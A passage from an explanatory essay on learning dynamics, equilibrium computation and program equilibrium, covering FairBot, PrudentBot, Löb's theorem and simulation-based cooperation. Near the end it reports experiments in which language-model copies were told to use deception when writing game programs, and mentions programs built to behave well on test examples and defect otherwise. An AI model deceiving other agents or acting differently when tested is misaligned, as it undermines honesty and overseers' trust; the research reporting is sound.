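The proof covers smooth rules that respond only to the present, under the usual definition of stability. Rules with some memory, called *higher-order* rules, do better. They can, for example, respond to where the others seem to be heading. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) reports that for any given mixed equilibrium, some higher-order rule can stabilise it, but every such rule also fails in some game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives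 two four-player games with the same mixed equilibrium, which one forward-looking rule can reach in the first game but not in the second. Agents would need to know which game they are in to pick a rule that works.

Knowing everyone's payoffs doesn't remove the problem either. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove that in some games, every rule that moves players continuously from their present strategies to the next, without chance or memory, has starting points from which play never settles into the set of equilibria. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop. The loop has a hole and the space of all strategies doesn't, so a rule that carried every starting point to the loop would be like shrinking a rubber sheet onto its own rim without tearing it, which is impossible.

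Milionis and colleagues show that a whole range of similar games has the same defect, even if players only need to reach an approximate equilibrium, where each player's payoff is within about 0.09 of the best available on a scale from 0 to 1. For games without special coincidences in their payoffs, they do find rules that always reach an equilibrium, but setting up such a rule appears to require finding the equilibria first.

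### How long the search takes

Finding an equilibrium can be very hard. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a computer can find one for a two-player zero-sum game, such as Holmes and Moriarty's, in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. But in 2006 computer scientists showed that for general games, even those with two players, the problem is as hard as any in a class called PPAD.

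Every problem in this class has a solution, but the argument that proves this doesn't give a fast way to find one. The argument resembles following a route through a huge network of one-way roads, where at most one road enters each town and at most one leaves. If a traveller starts in a town that no road enters, the route must end somewhere, because it can never return to a town it has already passed through. But it may pass through an astronomical number of towns first, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

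This also limits learning, because if some simple rule brought players to an equilibrium quickly in every game, a computer could follow the same rule and solve all these problems quickly. Most experts doubt that this is possible, though nobody has proved it impossible. The result is about the hardest cases as games get larger, so it is not an obstacle in the stag hunt, which is small enough to solve on paper.

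Players can find an approximate equilibrium by random search, but slowly. Suppose each player keeps her strategy while it is doing nearly as well as any other, and otherwise tries a new one at random. Eventually all of them will be satisfied at once, and they will then be at an approximate equilibrium. Several uncoupled rules reach approximate equilibria, but *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that with n players who have two actions each, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. A large group may therefore not reach one in any reasonable time, even if two players may.

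### Learning from regret

Correlated equilibrium, in which a chance device guides the players with private suggestions, is much easier to reach. A player can get there by tracking *regret*. After many rounds, Ann looks back at all the times she joined and works out how much more she would have earned by working alone each time. She also works out how much more she would have earned by joining each time she worked alone. In 2000 Hart and Mas-Colell described a simple rule that drives these regrets towards zero. After each round, she switches to another action with a probability proportional to her average regret for not having made that switch. The rule is uncoupled, since she needs only her own payoffs and a record of what happened.

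If every player's regrets vanish, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. This follows almost directly from the definition of correlated equilibrium. The record can serve as a chance device that picks a past round at random and suggests to each player the action she took in it. If she has no regret about an action, she couldn't have gained by departing from the suggestion to take it.

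For example, two drivers playing chicken might end up taking turns giving way. The driver who gives way gets 2, and would have got 0 by pressing on too. The driver who presses on gets 7, and would have got 6 by giving way. Neither has any regrets, and each gets 4.5 on average.

Many popular learning rules guarantee less, only that a player does as well as if she had taken any single fixed action throughout. This leads to *coarse* correlated equilibria, where players must decide whether to follow the device's suggestion before hearing it. Both kinds of guarantee are about averages, and Milionis and colleagues stress that day-to-day behaviour may never settle. Even in zero-sum games, the averages can approach an equilibrium while the players cycle or behave chaotically.

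Learning from regret is also one way players might arrive at something like a common prior. They don't need to start with one, because the frequencies in the record they have built together take its place. This requires a long shared history, so it doesn't work for strangers.

In the stag hunt, if neither agent has regrets, they can't keep making different choices much more than 3/8 of the time, which is the limit for any correlated equilibrium. But two agents who have always worked alone also have no regrets, because joining the hunt would have earned each of them nothing.

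## Agents that can read or run each other's code

Learning takes many rounds, so two agents who meet only once can't rely on it. But if the agents are programs, each could receive the other's source code before it acts. Ann's program would then have a complete and accurate description of Bob's, and vice versa.

Suppose Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma once. As before, each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Each submits a program that takes the other program's text as input and outputs an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which they choose programs, so neither could gain by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

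The regress remains even when agents have perfect information about each other. A natural program for Ann to write is "run Bob's program on mine, and do whatever it does". If Bob writes the same thing, each program keeps running the other and, as before, neither finishes. "Ann cooperates exactly when Bob does" has two solutions, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but the programs never reach either. Computer scientists have found three ways to avoid this regress.

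### Comparing texts

In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It compares the two texts without running its opponent. Moshe Tennenholtz described the same program in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium".

If Ann and Bob both submit this program, both cooperate and get 1. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 0. So both submitting it is an equilibrium, although cooperating is never a best response in the original game. Ann's program makes this possible by making her action depend on which program Bob submits.

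Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs such programs can sustain. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate his result, a *folk theorem*, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could get these payoffs by each following some mixed strategy, and no player gets less than the lowest payoff to which the others can hold them. In the prisoner's dilemma that lowest payoff is 0.

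This allows lopsided arrangements. Suppose the shared text has Ann cooperate 60 percent of the time and Bob always. Ann then gets 1.4 on average and Bob gets 0.2. Bob has no reason to submit another program, because Ann's program would defect against it and leave him with 0 at best. If Ann cooperated only 50 percent of the time, Bob could do equally well by submitting another program.

Comparing texts leads to cooperation only if the texts match exactly. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that one extra space would make two such programs defect against each other. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in one of them instead of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Two people can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but then they have already coordinated.

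### Looking for a proof

A sturdier program would look at what the other program does, not how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called *FairBot*, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

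Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this outcome is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and that seems to depend on the other finding a proof about it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that they cooperate.

The notation □A means "there is a proof of A in Peano arithmetic", a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Löb's theorem says that if Peano arithmetic proves □A → A ("if there is a proof of A, then A is true"), it also proves A. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove □A → A only for statements it can
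 already prove, so if it is consistent, it can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

Suppose arithmetic proves □A → A, and let L be the self-referential statement "if there is a proof of L, then A". If there is a proof of L, there is a proof that L has a proof, and the two together give a proof of A. So □L implies □A, which by assumption implies A. This is what L states, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, A follows.

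Now let A be "Ann's FairBot cooperates with Bob's" and let B be "Bob's FairBot cooperates with Ann's". Arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A. This is how the authors wrote the programs: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements provides a proof of each.
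4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, and each program finds it and cooperates. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, so they may be written in different programming languages. They can also use different proof systems, if both systems can prove everything provable in some common system that is strong enough for these five lines.

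### Why the joint behaviour is unique

Barasz and colleagues extend this to a class of programs they call *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on which statements about its opponent can be proved. These statements may be about what the opponent does against the agent itself or against certain simpler programs.

If a and b stand for "Ann's program cooperates" and "Bob's program cooperates", two modal agents that consider only each other give a pair of conditions:

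a ↔ φ₁(b)

b ↔ φ₂(a)

Substituting one into the other gives a ↔ φ₁(φ₂(a)), which has the same form as c₁ = f₁(f₂(c₁)). Here a theorem of logic guarantees exactly one solution, because the unknown appears only inside a □. Without the □, two programs that copy each other satisfy a ↔ b, which has two solutions.

One can find the solution by a calculation in stages. At stage 0, every statement of the form □A counts as true. At each later stage, □A counts as true if A was true at every earlier stage. Since each stage depends only on the ones before it, there is never a choice to make. The answers eventually stop changing, and the programs do whatever the final answer is. (Stage 0 stands for the possibility that arithmetic contradicts itself, in which case everything has a proof. Arithmetic can't rule this out.)

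Two FairBots cooperate at stage 0. At stage 1, each has cooperated at every earlier stage, so both cooperate again, and so on forever. Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates at stage 0 and defects from stage 1 onwards.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 1 when it could have got 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They argue that many things in the world count as unconditional cooperators if described in the right way, such as a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host sicker. The host has no obligation to reciprocate by spreading the virus to other people.

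*PrudentBot* corrects this with a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. For the second proof it may assume that arithmetic is consistent, which in the staged calculation means ignoring stage 0.

| Program | Opponent | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
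| FairBot | Always defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | PrudentBot or FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Always defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

The extra assumption is essential because PrudentBot cooperates with the constant defector at stage 0. If stage 0 counted in the second test, two PrudentBots would each fail the other's test and defect from stage 1 onwards. The reference to another program is also essential. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it must cooperate with the constant cooperator if it cooperates with FairBot.

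No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the code it reads. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with an opponent that always defects, so PrudentBot does badly against it. They doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they know of no precise way to exclude such opponents.

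### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described so far would search forever if no proof existed. A real program has to stop at some point, for instance after checking every proof of up to k symbols. This limit seems to bring the regress back, because Ann's program must find a proof about a program that is itself searching for a proof about hers, and a short proof can't contain a longer one.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, proved in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem still holds when proof length is limited. Two FairBots with limited searches cooperate if both search far enough, even if their limits differ. A proof can mention another proof without containing it, and the statement "there is a proof of at most a million symbols" is short. But checking every proof up to a useful length would take far too long on any real computer.

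The outcome also depends on what the programs try to prove. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, compare the limited FairBot with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two of these mirror-image programs prove that they will defect, and do, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. This follows from the fact that two limited FairBots prove that they will cooperate, because "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the proofs, and swapping them turns each program into the other.

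Duclaux and colleagues use the same symmetry to settle the open problem of what happens when a limited FairBot meets its mirror image. FairBot looks for a proof that the other program cooperates, and the other looks for a proof that FairBot defects. Swapping the labels turns either proof into the other without changing its length, so both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that its opponent cooperates, but the opponent would defect, which is impossible in a reliable proof system. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and exploits its opponent, which cooperates by default. The result holds for one particular proof system, and Duclaux and colleagues verified it with the proof-checking software Lean.

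### Simulation with a random stop

Running the other program is much easier than proving things about it, but two programs that run each other can loop forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to make the runs end. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program on its own source code and copies the result.

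If Ann and Bob both submit this program, hers may run his, which may run hers, and so on, but each run has a chance ε of being the last. The average number of runs in the chain, including the one that starts it, is

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε

The last program in the chain cooperates. The program that ran it copies that choice, and so does each earlier program, back to the first. So both programs are certain to cooperate, even though each run has only a small chance of cooperating without copying another.

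The random stop also removes the second solution. If Ann cooperates with probability p and Bob with probability q, then

p = ε + (1 − ε)q

q = ε + (1 − ε)p

With ε = 0, any p equal to q would do. With any positive ε, the only solution is p = q = 1.

To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose Bob submits some other program, which cooperates with probability q against Ann's. It can't behave one way in her simulation and another way in the real game, because it receives the same input in both. Ann's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and Bob's average payoff is

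2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

If ε is below 1/2, Bob's expected payoff rises with q, so he does best to cooperate for certain. A smaller ε gives defectors less but requires more runs.

| ε | Average number of runs | Payoff to a program that always defects | Payoff to a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.02 | 1 |

Oesterheld compares this program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the program, each simulation takes the place of the previous round. Other strategies that depend only on the previous round can be turned into programs in the same way. But like FairBot, this program cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and it loses ε on average against a constant defector.

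Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that if Ann submits the simulating program and Bob submits FairBot, both still cooperate and neither can gain by switching. Ann's program is certain to cooperate if Bob's does. If there is a proof that Ann's program cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and so Ann's program does too. Löb's theorem turns this implication into a proof that Ann's program cooperates, which is the proof FairBot searches for. This improves on comparing texts, because Ann and Bob don't need to use the same method.

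### Three or more programs

Simulation may never end when there are more than two players. With three, a program that simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. If ε is 0.1, each run starts an average of 1.8 more. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that with n opponents, each run starts n(1 − ε) new ones on average.

A program that simulates one opponent at random runs fewer simulations, but it may not know whom to punish. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, Bob and Carl can each either give all three players 3 or take 8 for themselves. Ann can do nothing, or fine one of them 3, which goes to the other. If Bob and Carl both give, everyone gets 6. If Bob takes while Carl gives, Bob gets 11, or 8 if Ann fines him. His payoff falls below 6 only if Carl also takes and Ann fines Bob, which leaves him with 5. If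 Ann simulates Bob and sees him take, she may not be able to tell whether he is the original offender or is punishing Carl for an offence he saw in his own simulation.

Cooper and colleagues' solution requires a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and uses the count to determine which imaginary round it is in. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs in all the earlier rounds by giving them the same list with some numbers removed from the front. The simulations can go no deeper than the count, so they always end. They give Ann's program the whole imaginary history, including who offended first.

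With a shared list, such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than the others can hold them to. Without one, they can still solve Ann's problem with Bob and Carl and sustain more payoffs than Oesterheld's original program could. But Cooper and colleagues prove that, without a shared list, no method based on simulation alone can sustain all the payoffs that comparing texts can. Exactly which payoffs simulation can sustain in that case is an open question.

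### Agents that are only partly transparent

One objection is that real agents don't share their source code. Trading firms, for example, have good reason to keep their programs secret from competitors. But people who want cooperation may choose to publish theirs. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of a charity that shows other donors the program it uses to allocate its money. He also thinks institutions already come fairly close to this, since others can read governments' constitutions, laws and stated policies, such as not negotiating with terrorists.

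In Duclaux and colleagues' model, a program receives only a set of probabilities about which program it faces. They consider the case where each player could replace any program he submits with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action he likes. If the players then choose their programs without randomizing, they can reach only outcomes that were already Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

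Even a good deal of information about another agent's program can be useless for cooperation. If Ann knows only which company built Bob's program, he can submit a defecting program from the same company. If she can test his program on a fixed set of examples, he can write one that behaves well on those and defects everywhere else. Oesterheld's simulation avoids this problem because the program cannot distinguish the test from the real game.

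A related objection is that nobody can prove much about a large neural network, even with all of its code and weights. Cooper and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer simulation, which only requires running the network. Filan replies that the proofs represent well-founded beliefs, and he hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for those too, though he admits this is uncertain.

Part of the argument holds without proofs. Suppose Ann reads Bob's program, predicts whether it will cooperate, and takes the action she predicts. If her prediction is correct with probability r, her action matches Bob's with probability r. The earlier calculation for agents who think alike therefore applies, and Bob should cooperate if r is above 3/4. Bob can thus have reason to cooperate even if Ann sometimes misreads his program, provided that he can't write it specifically to fool her.

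### Programs that read badly, and language models that read fairly well

That condition mattered in early contests. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs for the prisoner's dilemma that could read each other's code. Analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament, possibly the same one, in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

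Language models can read code less superficially. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperates. They removed the comments in one version and replaced all the names with meaningless strings in another, so that models couldn't rely on helpful labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned before answering.

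| Model | Original code | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Most of these figures are comfortably above 75 percent, and newer models may well do better. But these strategies weren't written to deceive a reader, and it is easier to predict how a program treats an opponent that always cooperates than how it treats another program that is reading it. Models made more mistakes with strategies that involved chance.

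Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 write its own programs. In each of ten stages, two copies of the model each wrote a program to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, after seeing the other's program from the previous stage. The programs could inspect each other's code as they ran. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other copy, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

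The copies with deceptive instructions didn't do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative copies lost only a moderate amount to them. The programs inspected each other's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. The model still reacted to its opponent, but it did so between stages by rewriting its program. The programs also became simpler and ended up close to tit for tat. In a simulated population where the more successful kinds spread, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive kind. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the copies that simply maximised their score took over.

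These results provide little evidence about cooperation through code in a single round. Over ten rounds, a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading the opponent's code, and the models' programs mostly did this.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. The model can recognise that two strategies have similar clauses about when to cooperate even if their wording differs, which an exact comparison of texts couldn't do. The drawback is that the outcome depends on the model's judgement.

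### Which equilibrium to write for

Letting agents read each other's code adds equilibria without removing the old ones. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any Nash equilibrium in definite actions is still an equilibrium when each player submits a program that always takes its equilibrium action. So two programs that always defect are in equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, as are two that always work alone in the stag hunt. Oesterheld said more generally in his earlier AXRP interview that more opportunities to reach good equilibria often mean more equilibria, which usually makes it harder to choose one.

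Players can fail to agree on an arrangement even in the prisoner's dilemma, where the choice seems easy because their positions are the same and mutual cooperation treats them equally. Ann could submit a program that accepts only the arrangement in which she cooperates 60 percent of the time. If Bob's program accepts only full cooperation, each program punishes the other and both players get 0. Barasz and colleagues list this among their open problems. Programs like theirs turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems, and the researchers have no method for solving those.

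A program that accurately reads its opponent's code can also lose to one that reads nothing. In the game of chicken, suppose Ann's program predicts what Bob's will do and makes the best response. Bob can submit a program that always presses on. Ann's program then gives way, so he gets 7 and she gets 2. She could instead submit a program that presses on against any program that always does so, but if Bob has already committed to his, both get 0.

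When the players' interests coincide, a program's text can at least carry a message to whoever reads it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) prints two programs that language models wrote for the Climbing Game, in which two players get 11 points if both choose one particular action. In the run shown, each final program always chooses that action. One includes the comment "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." The other has a comment containing a promise to match and a request that its partner keep going.
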